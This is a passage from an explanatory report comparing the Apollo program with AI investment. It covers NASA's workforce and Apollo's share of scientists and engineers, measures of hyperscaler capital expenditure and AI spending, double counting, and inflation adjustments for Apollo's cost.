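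A peak in AI spending therefore would not mean that AGI was three years away. Spending could peak because revenue had disappointed investors, lenders had grown cautious, builders could not get enough electricity, or chips had become cheaper faster than demand grew. Federal spending on energy technology, for example, peaked in 1980 and fell through the following decade as oil prices dropped, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the United States had not achieved energy independence.

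The three-year gap is not a general pattern either. The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the peak year for Manhattan Project funding, which would put the peak in the same fiscal year as the first bomb test, in July 1945. That date is doubtful, because the service also reports that funding in the peak year was 1% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP, which fits 1944 or 1945 much better. In 1946, outlays were only a quarter of GDP, so 0.4% of GDP would have been 1.6% of outlays. Whichever year is right, the peak came at most about a year before the test.

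A peak is also hard to recognize when it happens. An observer in the summer of 1966 would have seen three years of nearly level spending on Apollo and could not have known whether it was about to rise again. In cash terms, spending did rise slightly the next year. Analysts who apply the Rayleigh model to unfinished defense contracts face the same difficulty, even though they know what the contractor has agreed to deliver. In earlier work by Davis and colleagues, estimates made early in a program fell short of the final cost by 30% on average.

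Continued growth in AI spending is an equally poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Inferring from Apollo that AGI must be more than three years away, because spending has not yet peaked, requires the same assumption that AI companies are paying for one project that ends when AGI arrives.

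## Who were the 400,000 people, and how many of America's scientists and engineers did Apollo take?

The figure of 400,000 covers everyone working for NASA, on any program, when its workforce peaked in mid-1965. Probably between 240,000 and 285,000 of them worked on Apollo. Apollo employed roughly 4% of the country's scientists and engineers, who made up less than half of the program's workforce.

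### Where the number comes from

Most versions of the figure go back to a table in Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt's *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (1976). The table lists 376,700 contractor employees working for NASA and 34,300 employees of the agency itself on June 30, 1965, a total of 411,000. In ClearanceJobs' *How Government Contractors Helped Send a Man to the Moon* (2019), a NASA spokesperson gave almost the same breakdown, with 377,000 contractors and 33,200 federal employees. The 33,200 is probably a count of positions rather than people, because it matches another table in the data book that lists the permanent positions NASA had budgeted for the end of fiscal 1965.

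James Webb, who ran NASA until 1968, gave a different breakdown in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, which NASA published in 1975. He counted 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA centers and 10,000 in universities, or 433,000 in all, but gave no date or source. Universities may account for a little of the gap between his total and the data book's. They make up 1.7% of the data book's total, or about 7,000 people, but that figure leaves out the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology ran for NASA.

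Both accounts cover all of NASA. The table's title is "Total NASA Employment," and Webb wrote of "NASA's work force." Later writers have often counted all of these people as Apollo workers. Andrews (2016) writes in *10 Things You May Not Know About the Apollo Program* that 34,000 NASA employees and 375,000 contractors took part in the moon program, under a heading that rounds the total up to "nearly half a million." American Spacecraft likewise describes the 376,700 as people working on Apollo.

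The contractor figures are also rough. The law required NASA to report its own staff accurately, but in the early years there was no system for reporting contractors' staff. Van Nimmen and colleagues call the totals "approximations." About a fifth of the 411,000 people, or 85,000, are listed under materials and supplies. NASA made almost 300,000 purchases and other procurement actions in 1965, and it can hardly have counted the workers behind each one. It presumably estimated many of them from its spending, although the data book does not explain the method.

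### How much of the workforce was Apollo's

The data book divides the workforce by NASA program office. In 1965 human spaceflight had 69.3%, or about 285,000 people. Space science had 15%, advanced research 10%, and tracking most of the rest. The human spaceflight figure is an imperfect measure of Apollo's workforce because it includes Gemini, which was flying crews that year, and omits the tracking staff who served both programs.

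Apollo's share of NASA's spending provides another estimate of its share of the workforce. The table below divides Dreier's figures for Apollo's yearly obligations by NASA's total obligations, which the data book also lists, and applies that share to the workforce. The calculation assumes that a dollar spent on Apollo employed as many people as a dollar spent on NASA's other work.

| June 30 | Contractors' staff | NASA staff | Total | Apollo's share of obligations | Implied Apollo workforce |
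| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 36,500 | 10,200 | 46,700 | 12% | 6,000 |
| 1961 | 57,500 | 17,500 | 75,000 | 33% | 25,000 |
| 1962 | 115,500 | 23,700 | 139,200 | 52% | 72,000 |
| 1963 | 218,400 | 29,900 | 248,300 | 58% | 144,000 |
| 1964 | 347,100 | 32,500 | 379,600 | 65% | 247,000 |
| 1965 | 376,700 | 34,300 | 411,000 | 58% | 239,000 |
| 1966 | 360,000 | 36,000 | 396,000 | 62% | 247,000 |
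| 1967 | 272,900 | 36,200 | 309,100 | 67% | 208,000 |
| 1968 | 211,200 | 35,000 | 246,200 | 67% | 164,000 |

On this estimate, Apollo's workforce stayed at about 240,000 to 250,000 people from 1964 to 1966, and its budget was similarly steady. Van Nimmen and colleagues write that the moon landing was never more than 60% of NASA's effort, which would mean at most 247,000 people in 1965. Apollo's share of NASA's spending was above 60% in four of the nine years, perhaps because Dreier counted buildings and overhead that NASA did not always charge to Apollo.

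Apollo relied on contractors more heavily than the rest of NASA did. In fiscal 1965 NASA assigned 9,369 of its 33,200 permanent positions to Apollo, or 28%. About a third of the 33,200 were in general administration and support, which served every program. Without those, Apollo's share was 42%, still well below its share of NASA's money.

### Headcount, participants and person-years

A peak headcount covers only the people at work on one day. Many more took part over the life of the program, because workers left and others replaced them. NASA itself, for example, had 16,536 permanent employees in June 1961 and hired 39,131 more over the next seven years, according to the data book's personnel tables. About 55,700 people therefore held a permanent NASA job at some point in that period (slightly fewer if NASA hired some of them twice), although no half-yearly count was higher than 33,722.

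If contractors' staff turned over at the same rate, about 680,000 people worked for NASA at some time in the 1960s, and about 400,000 of them worked on Apollo. The popular figure may therefore be roughly right as a count of everyone who ever worked on Apollo, but only by coincidence. Nobody appears to have measured the contractors' turnover, and an engineer who moved from one contractor to another would be counted twice.

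The person-year, one person working for one year, is the more useful unit for comparing Apollo's labor with that of another effort, such as AI research. Adding up the June counts gives 2.25 million person-years for NASA from 1960 to 1968, including 1.35 million for Apollo. Averaging the counts at the start and end of each fiscal year gives a slightly lower total for Apollo, about 1.3 million.

The later years take more guesswork because the table stops in 1968. Webb wrote that the total workforce had fallen by 190,000 by 1969, which would leave 243,000, and that it was down to 126,000 by 1974. If it fell steadily between those dates, and Apollo's share of the workforce again followed its share of the spending, the years from 1969 to 1973 add about 350,000 person-years. That brings Apollo's total to about 1.7 million.

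Aerospace industry figures provide a check on this estimate. In 1966 the industry employed an average of 1,298,000 people and paid them $11.2 billion, or 46.4% of its sales, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1967* (1967). Sales therefore came to about $18,600 per worker. At that rate, Apollo's $25.8 billion would have paid for 1.4 million person-years. This should be somewhat too low, because it leaves out workers at outside firms that made the industry's materials and parts, whom NASA's count includes. A range of 1.4 million to 1.7 million person-years is reasonable.

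### What the workers did

Scientists and engineers made up 21% of NASA's total workforce in 1965. They were more common on the agency's own staff, at 39%, than among its contractors, at 19%. The data book gives a full breakdown only for NASA's own employees. In June 1965 they included:

- 13,265 scientists and engineers
- 6,906 people in trades and labor
- 5,972 clerical staff
- 4,144 technicians, drafters, inspectors and other technical support staff
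- 3,762 professional administrators, such as contract and finance specialists

When NASA opened in 1958, trades and labor workers were its largest group, at 45% of the staff. The agency's predecessor had done most of its research in its own laboratories. By 1968, trades and labor workers were only 15% of the staff because contractors were doing most of the building.

In 1965, about 304,000 of the contractors' workers were not scientists or engineers. They included machinists, welders, electricians, inspectors, clerks, and the seamstresses at International Latex in Delaware who sewed the spacesuits. Secretaries handled much of the program's information. Smithsonian Magazine's *Twenty People Who Made Apollo Happen* describes Jamye Flowers, who started work in the astronaut office in Houston at 18, about a week after finishing high school.

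NASA's own engineers mostly planned the program, wrote specifications, awarded contracts and checked the results, and some disliked leaving the hands-on work to others. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* reports that more than 500 contractors worked on Apollo and describes a dispute over how closely to supervise them. When problems appeared in the Saturn V's second stage, von Braun's engineers in Alabama began taking apart every stage North American Aviation delivered, which nearly halted production. Webb told them to stop, saying, "We've got to trust American industry." One engineer then held up a rag they had found inside the hardware. In the compromise that followed, NASA would spend 10% of its funding to keep enough expertise in-house, partly to check the contractors' work.

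Apollo employed construction workers mainly in its early years. People paid from the construction budget, including those at suppliers, fell from 17.5% of the workforce in 1964 (about 66,000) to 3.4% in 1968 (about 8,000). The number of scientists and engineers peaked in 1966, a year after the workforce as a whole.

Contractors accounted for nearly all of the growth and the cuts. Their staff on NASA work roughly doubled in the year to June 1962 and again in the year to June 1963. It then fell by 44% between 1965 and 1968, before the first moon landing. NASA's own staff grew until 1967 and barely shrank the following year. It shrank more in the next decade, from 33,929 people in 1969 to 23,779 in 1978, according to a later NASA data book.

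Webb called the workforce reduction "certainly an administrative record." His drop of 190,000 by 1969 is larger than the table's 165,000, mainly because he used a higher peak figure. The two accounts end at almost the same level, 243,000 and 246,200.

The wider aerospace industry was hiring while NASA's contractors cut back. Its employment grew by 14.6% in 1966 and passed 1.4 million in 1968, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1969* (1969). Many people who left space work could have moved to aircraft or missiles, sometimes within the same company, though these totals don't show how many did. Even in 1966, the number of people doing NASA work at its contractors and suppliers was equal to only 28% of the aerospace industry's workforce, and some of those people worked in other industries.

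### Apollo's share of scientists and engineers

At the 1966 peak, 91,700 scientists and engineers worked for NASA and its contractors. The human spaceflight office had 68% of them, or about 63,000. Estimating the number on Apollo from its share of spending instead gives about 57,000.

The United States had roughly 1.4 million working scientists and engineers in the mid-1960s. Between 6% and 7% of them therefore worked on NASA projects, including about 4% on Apollo. The national total is approximate and depends on who counts as an engineer. Apollo's share would be 4.8% if the true total were 1.2 million, and 3.6% if it were 1.6 million.

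Apollo's share was larger among the roughly half a million American scientists and engineers who worked in research and development. If they had all done such work, Apollo's scientists and engineers would have made up about 11% of this group, and those in NASA's whole workforce about 18%. These are upper limits, because many Apollo engineers supervised manufacturing, tested finished parts or ran facilities.

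In 1965 only about 3% of NASA's scientists and engineers, or roughly 2,700 people, were at universities and nonprofit institutions, again not counting MIT and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

### The 1963 dispute over talent

Critics argued in 1963 that Apollo was taking scientists and engineers whom other fields needed more. Philip Abelson, a physicist who edited the journal *Science*, told a Senate committee in June that the space program was diverting talent from almost every area of science, technology and medicine, and might delay progress against cancer and mental illness. Webb later summarized the critics' complaint as "too great a drain on our scientific, engineering, and productive resources." Some also thought robotic probes could do everything necessary in space, in which case the country would be giving up other research for very little.

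Vice President Lyndon Johnson defended the program in a report he sent to Kennedy on May 13, 1963. Webb's answer, as he recalled it in 1975, was that NASA wanted companies and universities to gain from the work they did for it and was "determined not to deplete their capability" to pursue their own goals. NASA also paid for graduate students' training, which would add to the supply of scientists, but only after several years.

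The employment figures give each side some support. NASA's share of the country's scientists and engineers was small. In June 1963 it was 59,200 people, or a little over 4%, though the share later grew. But the number had risen by 26,000 from 33,200 a year earlier, when American colleges were awarding only about 35,000 bachelor's degrees in engineering a year. A laboratory trying to hire in 1963 would have noticed that growth far more than NASA's share of the existing workforce.

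The increase does not measure how many people other fields lost. Companies that had been building missiles could move their engineers to NASA contracts, which would add to the space workforce without taking anyone from a hospital or university laboratory. The growth also ended soon after the dispute. The number of scientists and engineers on NASA work rose by another 22,000 in the year to June 1964, but by only about 5,000 in each of the next two years, and then it fell. Abelson was speaking when the expansion was near its fastest and its eventual size was hard to predict.

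A stronger test would compare progress in a field such as cancer research with what it would have been without Apollo, but no such measurement exists. Abelson's specific warning about medicine is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. The small number of university researchers on NASA's work is some evidence against it, but does not rule out a loss, because the university figures would not include students who took jobs in industry when they might have stayed in research.

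### What NASA's contracts did for local industry

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, measured the space race's effect on manufacturing in the places where contractors worked, using data on large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Their main difficulty was that NASA chose firms that were already good at relevant work and might have grown without the contracts, so Kantor and Whalley looked for a measure of space capability that did not depend on NASA's choices.

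The researchers used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies that a space program needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialized in those technologies, and compared those local industries with others before and after the space race began. The two groups had grown at similar rates before it, which makes it more likely that the space race caused the later difference.

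The favored industries grew by 35% to 50% more than the others in employment, output and capital, Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). Other industries in the same counties and neighboring counties did not share in the growth. The favored firms became larger but not clearly more productive. The effects were not much greater by the late 1980s, when new technology would have had time to spread. Each dollar of NASA spending raised output by about 30 cents.

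That last figure is much less certain than the rest. *Moonshot*, the working-paper version by Kantor and Whalley (2023), put the gain at $1.60 per dollar and called the program's economic effects "meaningful," while the published abstract calls them "modest." Both versions found little sign that new technology had spread to other local firms. They cover only manufacturing and leave out NASA's spending at universities and its own centers, so they probably miss some of the benefit.

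In the working paper, Kantor and Whalley used patents to follow individual inventors and found that those in space industries moved toward the places where space work was concentrated. This is evidence that the program drew skilled people from one part of the country to another, but it does not show whether they changed fields or what they would otherwise have invented.

Kantor thinks the space race "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. If he is right, Apollo competed mainly for engineers and less for the basic scientists whom critics most feared losing, and other industries got little back for the engineers they gave up. In a summary from Florida State University (2026), his employer, Kantor describes the economic results as "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume." Whalley thinks people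 should judge such a program mainly by how much they value completing its mission.

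## What counts as AI investment in the headline comparisons?

Most comparisons between AI and Apollo use the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up this spending each quarter and gets just over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. These figures are too broad in some ways and too narrow in others to measure AI investment well. Other definitions give annual totals from about $160 billion to $2.5 trillion.

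### Capital expenditure in 2026

The table uses Fitzgerald's figures, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's January entry is his estimate.

| Company | Third quarter | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140+ | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | 640+ | 720–740 |

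The companies' own statements support these numbers. Meta reported $34.91 billion for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave analysts both the $45.2 billion and the $170 billion. The cash flow figures in Amazon's earnings release (2026) imply that it spent a net $210.7 billion on property and equipment in the twelve months to September.

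Amazon's quarterly figure depends on whether it includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Fitzgerald includes them. 鲍's Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion, probably without them.

The full-year figures are still plans. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). That is at least a fifth more than it has ever spent in a quarter.

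### What the total includes besides AI

Amazon's spending is the most mixed. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that its $220 billion also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion spent in the third quarter, or 65%. (Fitzgerald puts the share above 73%, which does not fit his dollar figures.) The other $27.6 billion went to the rest of the company, which includes warehouses, a grocery business, a pharmacy and a satellite network. That one quarter of spending outside AWS equals about two-thirds of what Apollo cost in its most expensive year, in 2025 dollars.

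Even the money spent on data centers is only partly for AI, because it also pays for ordinary cloud services. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter went to short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. GPUs do most of the arithmetic in AI, while CPUs run conventional software and help run AI servers. Alphabet told investors that 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers, but this breakdown does not separate AI from web search or video.

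According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's AI computing power went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. These systems use the same kind of neural network as chatbots, so they are AI in the technical sense, but they have little to do with AGI. A comparison that presents AI spending as a bet on AGI should leave them out.

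Amazon comes closest to giving an AI figure. Its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over the past year, and it attributes the increase "primarily" to AI. If all of the increase was for AI and none of the earlier spending was, AI would account for 45% of the twelve-month total. The true share is probably higher, since Amazon was already building for AI the year before.

### What the total leaves out

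The four-company total excludes most salaries and electricity, as well as spending by all other builders. Lightsource estimates that adding Oracle raises the total to $775–800 billion. That figure still excludes xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX), the Chinese technology companies, and specialized cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

Leased buildings are harder to classify. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and it will rent the finished buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Its partners are paying for the rest now, so Meta's capital expenditure excludes most of the construction cost.

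Alphabet's future commitments are larger than the annual spending of all four companies. At the end of September it had committed to $924 billion in purchases and $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun. These commitments total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Like Apollo's obligations, they are promises to pay, but they cover many years rather than one fiscal year at a time, and they include energy and inventory for Alphabet's chip sales. Adding them to capital expenditure would also count some equipment twice, once when Alphabet orders it and again when it pays.

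### Rival definitions

To isolate AI's part of the spending, economists have to estimate what companies would have bought anyway. Epoch AI does this for the United States with government statistics. It takes investment in computers and related equipment as a share of GDP, extends the 2015–2022 trend to the present, and attributes everything above the trend to AI. It then adds data center construction and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. This method may attribute too much to AI, because some of the extra computers may have nothing to do with it. It may also attribute too little, because companies may have cut other computer purchases to pay for AI.

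Figures from *America's $1T AI Gamble*, an article in the economics newsletter Apricitas, allow a rough version of the calculation for early 2026. Computer investment was $270 billion a year, up 77% from late 2022, when it must have been about $150 billion. If it had only grown as fast as the economy, it would have reached perhaps $180 billion, so about $90 billion is above trend. Data center construction adds $42 billion, and Epoch AI's figures imply about $25 billion for the main type of networking equipment in late 2025. The total is about $160 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP, which is close to Apollo's share at its peak.

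That estimate is crude and probably low. Apricitas adjusts computer spending for price changes and Epoch AI does not. Computer parts are also hard to track in official statistics. The United States was importing computers and parts at a rate of nearly $400 billion a year, far more than the $270 billion counted as investment.

Apricitas itself uses a much broader definition. It adds construction, computers and all software investment, which was running at $750 billion a year, and gets more than $1 trillion, or 3.5% of GDP. It describes the AI boom as "vastly exceeding the Manhattan or Apollo projects." Software makes up 70% of the total and includes payroll systems, games and everything else that companies wrote or bought. A growing part of it is for AI, but Apricitas does not estimate how much. Without software, the total is $312 billion, or about 1% of GDP, which is still twice Apollo's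 peak share but not vastly more.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment worldwide will be about $1 trillion in 2026, or 0.9% of world GDP, and expects that share to reach 1.4% by 2028. For the United States, it estimates $581 billion, or 1.8% of GDP, rising to 2.8% by 2028. Although the bank counts private companies and businesses other than hyperscalers, its US total is well below the $794 billion in capital expenditure projected for US hyperscalers alone. Hyperscalers also build abroad, which could explain most of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 70% of their capital expenditure is in the United States, which would be $556 billion of the $794 billion.

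| Measure | Area | Billions of dollars a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers above trend, data centers and networking (rough estimate, early 2026) | United States | 160 |
| All computers and data center construction (Apricitas, early 2026) | United States | 312 |
| AI investment (Goldman Sachs, 2026) | United States | 581 |
| Capital expenditure of four hyperscalers (2026 plans) | Worldwide | 720–740 |
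| The same with Oracle (Lightsource, 2026) | Worldwide | 775–800 |
| AI investment (Goldman Sachs, 2026) | Worldwide | about 1,000 |
| Computers, data centers and all software (Apricitas, early 2026) | United States | 1,060 |
| "AI spending" in forecasts cited by TechRadar (2026) | Worldwide | 2,500 |

Epoch AI, like Goldman Sachs, expects worldwide capital expenditure on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both rely partly on the same company reports. The forecasts of $2.5 trillion that TechRadar cites are two and a half times as large, so they must include much besides chips and data centers.

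### The Wall Street Journal and Reuters comparisons

In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal compared AI spending with the largest projects in American history as a share of GDP. *In 2026, more money will be spent on AI*, a summary on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, gives the AI figure as the $670 billion that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet planned to spend that year. In this comparison, AI ranked second, behind the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 and ahead of the railroad expansion of the 1850s, Apollo and the interstate highways.

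The $670 billion is the capital expenditure that investors expected from the four companies at the start of the year. Other estimates from early 2026 were $630 billion and $650 billion. The estimates differ partly because Microsoft had not published a full-year plan. The companies have since raised their plans above all three estimates. American GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, so $670 billion is 2.1% of it.

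The comparison must use an annual figure for Apollo. The program's yearly shares of GDP add up to 3.4%, so a ranking by total cost would have put Apollo above AI's single-year share of 2.1%. Apollo's annual share peaked at 0.50% in fiscal 1964 and averaged 0.24% over fourteen years, so AI's share is about four times Apollo's peak and nine times its average. The Louisiana Purchase was a single transaction, so its annual and total costs are the same.

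The AI percentage is also somewhat too high, because it divides worldwide spending by American GDP. If 70% of the money stays in the United States, the share falls to about 1.5%. Leaving out the third of Amazon's spending that goes to businesses other than AWS lowers it to about 1.3%. That is still well over twice Apollo's peak share, so the Journal is still right to rank AI above Apollo, but the margin is smaller. Most of the computers also come from abroad. According to Apricitas, AI investment net of imports contributed only 0.3 percentage points to American growth in a quarter when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.4%.

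The Reuters comparison sets $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 against Apollo's inflation-adjusted cost of $250 billion to $300 billion. The two totals cover periods of similar length, which makes the comparison fairer in that respect than comparing one year of AI investment with all of Apollo. But they differ in what the money paid for. TechRadar attributes the comparison to Reuters and to Stanford University's AI Index, whose series on corporate investment includes acquisitions and purchases of shares as well as new funding. When one company buys another, the money goes to the sellers and isn't necessarily used to hire researchers or build anything. NASA's $25.8 billion, by contrast, paid for work and equipment.

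Other cumulative totals look similar by coincidence. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment since 2022 to reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. Fitzgerald calculates that the four hyperscalers have spent more than $2 trillion on capital assets in their entire history, including data centers and warehouses built long before ChatGPT.

### How one dollar becomes several

Money for AI usually passes through several companies, and each of them records it. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into an AI lab, which spends all of it renting computers from a cloud company. The cloud company spends $80 million of that building data center capacity to supply the computers, and the other $20 million covers electricity, staff and profit. Of the $80 million, $50 million goes to a chipmaker.

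| Company | What it records | Millions of dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI lab | Investment received | 100 |
| AI lab | Spending on computing power | 100 |
| Cloud company | Capital expenditure | 80 |
| Chipmaker | Sales of AI chips | 50 |
| Sum of the entries | | 330 |

Each entry is correct, but together they add up to more than three times what the investor put in, and the new data center capacity cost only $80 million. A writer combining investment in AI labs with investment in data centers might add only the funding and the capital expenditure, which gives $180 million.

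Some real chains are circular. Amazon invests in Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models, and also rents computing power to it. A cloud company in that position invests money that later returns to it as revenue, and it then spends on data centers to earn that revenue. Microsoft also rents computing power to OpenAI, and *FY27 Q1*, its earnings release for the September quarter, reports the effect of its investments in OpenAI separately from its other profits. OpenAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the companies that signed new agreements with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in the same quarter, so a company at the end of one chain can be a customer at the start of another.

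Counting gains on shares as spending can inflate the totals further. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of other income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. That is more than Apollo's inflation-adjusted cost in its peak year, but it reflects gains in the value of Amazon's holdings rather than spending on research or data centers.

Counting only capital expenditure avoids most double counting, since a company that rents a server does not normally record the rent as capital expenditure. Finance leases are the exception, because both the owner and the renter may count the same equipment. Goldman Sachs acknowledges some risk of double counting in its own estimate for that reason. Adding OpenAI's data center commitments of roughly $1.4 trillion to the spending of the companies that build those data centers would be a much larger error.

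### Research and serving customers

Apollo's budget paid for developing and flying one system. The same AI chip can be used for both training and inference, so it is not possible to tell from its purchase how it will be used. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so a server that helped train one model could spend most of that time running later models.

The cloud companies mostly justify their spending by pointing to customer demand. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and AWS's grew by 39%. Hood said Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. Usage of Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models for businesses, rose nearly seventeenfold in a year. Fitzgerald also counted how often executives said "superintelligence" on their earnings calls and found no mentions at Amazon or Google.

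Cloud revenue is a poor measure of how much computing power goes to serving the public, though, because AI labs are also cloud customers. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon to train a model, Amazon records revenue from computing power used for research. The labs are a better place to start when estimating how much goes to research.

Epoch AI estimated the computing power of three AI labs at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at its data centers, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100s. Anthropic probably had over 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. The world had about 16 million in operation if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six, so the three labs together had 20% to 30% of the total.

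The labs inside Google and Meta are harder to measure because they share chips with the rest of their companies. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and sells access to Google's own models. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI guesses that their labs used roughly half of it. The five labs therefore had roughly 35% to 45% of the world total. Smaller developers, recommender systems, image generators and programs for biology and robotics probably used much of the rest.

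Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. The labs' share has probably grown since, because OpenAI was quadrupling its computing power each year while the world's total was tripling. But even if the five labs now have half of the world's total, that includes the chips used to answer users' questions.

None of the labs regularly reports how it divides its computing power between research and users. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing power in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Those sums cover training, experiments and running ChatGPT. Running a model can itself be expensive. Meta told investors that its AI model, Muse, is "very compute-intensive to run" and that the company hopes to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year.

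Even inside a lab, developing models and running them overlap. Developers often have a model write thousands of answers, score them and train it on the best, which means that much of their research consists of running models. Counting only each model's final training run would leave out this work and the failed experiments. Apollo's budget included its test flights and discarded designs, so a fair comparison should include the labs' experiments.

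### The closest match to Apollo's development budget

The AI spending most like Apollo's is what the leading labs spend on developing more capable models. The amount is uncertain, but the available figures set rough limits. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, and would spend $21 billion over the year if it stayed at the second-quarter level. It will probably spend more, since it has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's computers. Together, the two labs therefore account for at least $70 billion.

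Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the five leading labs had a little over twice as much computing power as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If costs are proportional to computing power, the five labs together will spend about $160 billion on computing power in 2026. If between one-third and two-thirds of that is for research, they will spend $50 billion to $110 billion on computing power for research.

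This sum leaves out researchers' pay, whereas Apollo's budget included pay for both NASA and contractor staff. It also includes computing power as a rental cost, which spreads the cost of buildings and chips over their useful lives, while Apollo's accounts recorded the full price of a launch pad when NASA ordered it. A lab that owns its chips may pay less than one that rents them, and the five labs' costs may have diverged since 2025.

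Apollo cost about $42 billion in its most expensive year, in 2025 dollars. The hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure for 2026 is seventeen times that, while the AI labs' spending on computing for research is one to three times that. The larger multiple covers an entire industry's construction, most of which would go ahead anyway to serve customers. The smaller one combines the spending of five competitors, which duplicate much of one another's work. If OpenAI devoted half of its 2026 computing budget to research, it would spend $25 billion, about 60% of Apollo's cost in its peak year.

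## Do adjustments for inflation and GDP make the two comparable?

Apollo cost $25.8 billion, which is equivalent to about $195 billion to more than $1 trillion in 2026 terms, depending on the method of adjustment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion this year, which is more than the cost of the entire Apollo program by some measures and less by others.

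### What each adjustment measures

An old sum of money has no single correct conversion, because "what was it worth?" can mean several things. Williamson and Cain are economists who write for MeasuringWorth, a website that converts historical sums into modern ones. In *Defining Measures of Worth*, they start from opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that someone gave up. They argue that people rely too heavily on the consumer price index (CPI) and should often report more than one measure.

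The CPI tracks the prices of things households buy, such as food, clothing and housing. Adjusting Apollo's spending by the CPI shows how much ordinary consumption the same money would have paid for. The index stood at 333.918 in July 2026, up 3.4% from a year earlier, according to NYSUT's *Consumer Price Index July 2026* (2026), a bulletin from New York's teachers' union. Converting each year of Apollo's spending to July 2026 prices gives a total of about $255 billion.

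The GDP deflator covers everything the economy produces, including machinery, buildings and government services. Officer and Williamson, in *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, prefer it to the CPI for government projects and business investment, since NASA and cloud companies don't buy what households buy. The deflator has risen more slowly than the CPI since the 1960s, so it gives a lower cost for Apollo, about $195 billion.

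NASA's New Start Index is narrower than either. It estimates what the agency would now pay for the same work. Labor makes up 83% of the index, materials 12% and other costs 5%, according to a guide by NASA (2022), and most of the labor portion follows the pay of professional, scientific and technical workers. Their pay has risen faster than prices in general. Arthur, Ramsay and Samanta Roy (2004), in *A Budgetary Analysis of NASA’s New Vision for Space Exploration*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found that NASA's index outpaced the GDP price index by more than one percentage point a year from 1960 to 2004. A gap of one point a year compounds to about 55% over 44 years. A conference paper, *NASA New Start Inflation Index*, attributes the high inflation to specialized workers, unusual materials and the practice of building only one of each design.

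NASA acknowledges that the index doesn't adjust for rising productivity, and gives computers as the classic example. Apollo's $309 billion in 2025 dollars is therefore what the same labor and materials would cost in 2025, but a moon landing with modern technology could cost less or more. Arthur and colleagues noted that electronics had become cheaper, but that new generations of military equipment usually cost more than the old ones. NASA expected its next crew vehicle to cost $730 million, compared with an average of $450 million for an Apollo command and service module, both in 2005 dollars.

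Share of GDP does not involve prices. MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* recommends it for judging how important a project was to a country, because less labor and material was available for all projects in the past. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. The Empire State Building cost $41 million in 1931, which Officer and Williamson put in 2011 terms at $507 million by the GDP deflator, $606 million by the CPI, $2.15 billion by production workers' pay and $8.1 billion by share of GDP.

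The same methods give the following results for Apollo. The figure for NASA's index is based on the assumption that the index rose as fast as the CPI over the past year.

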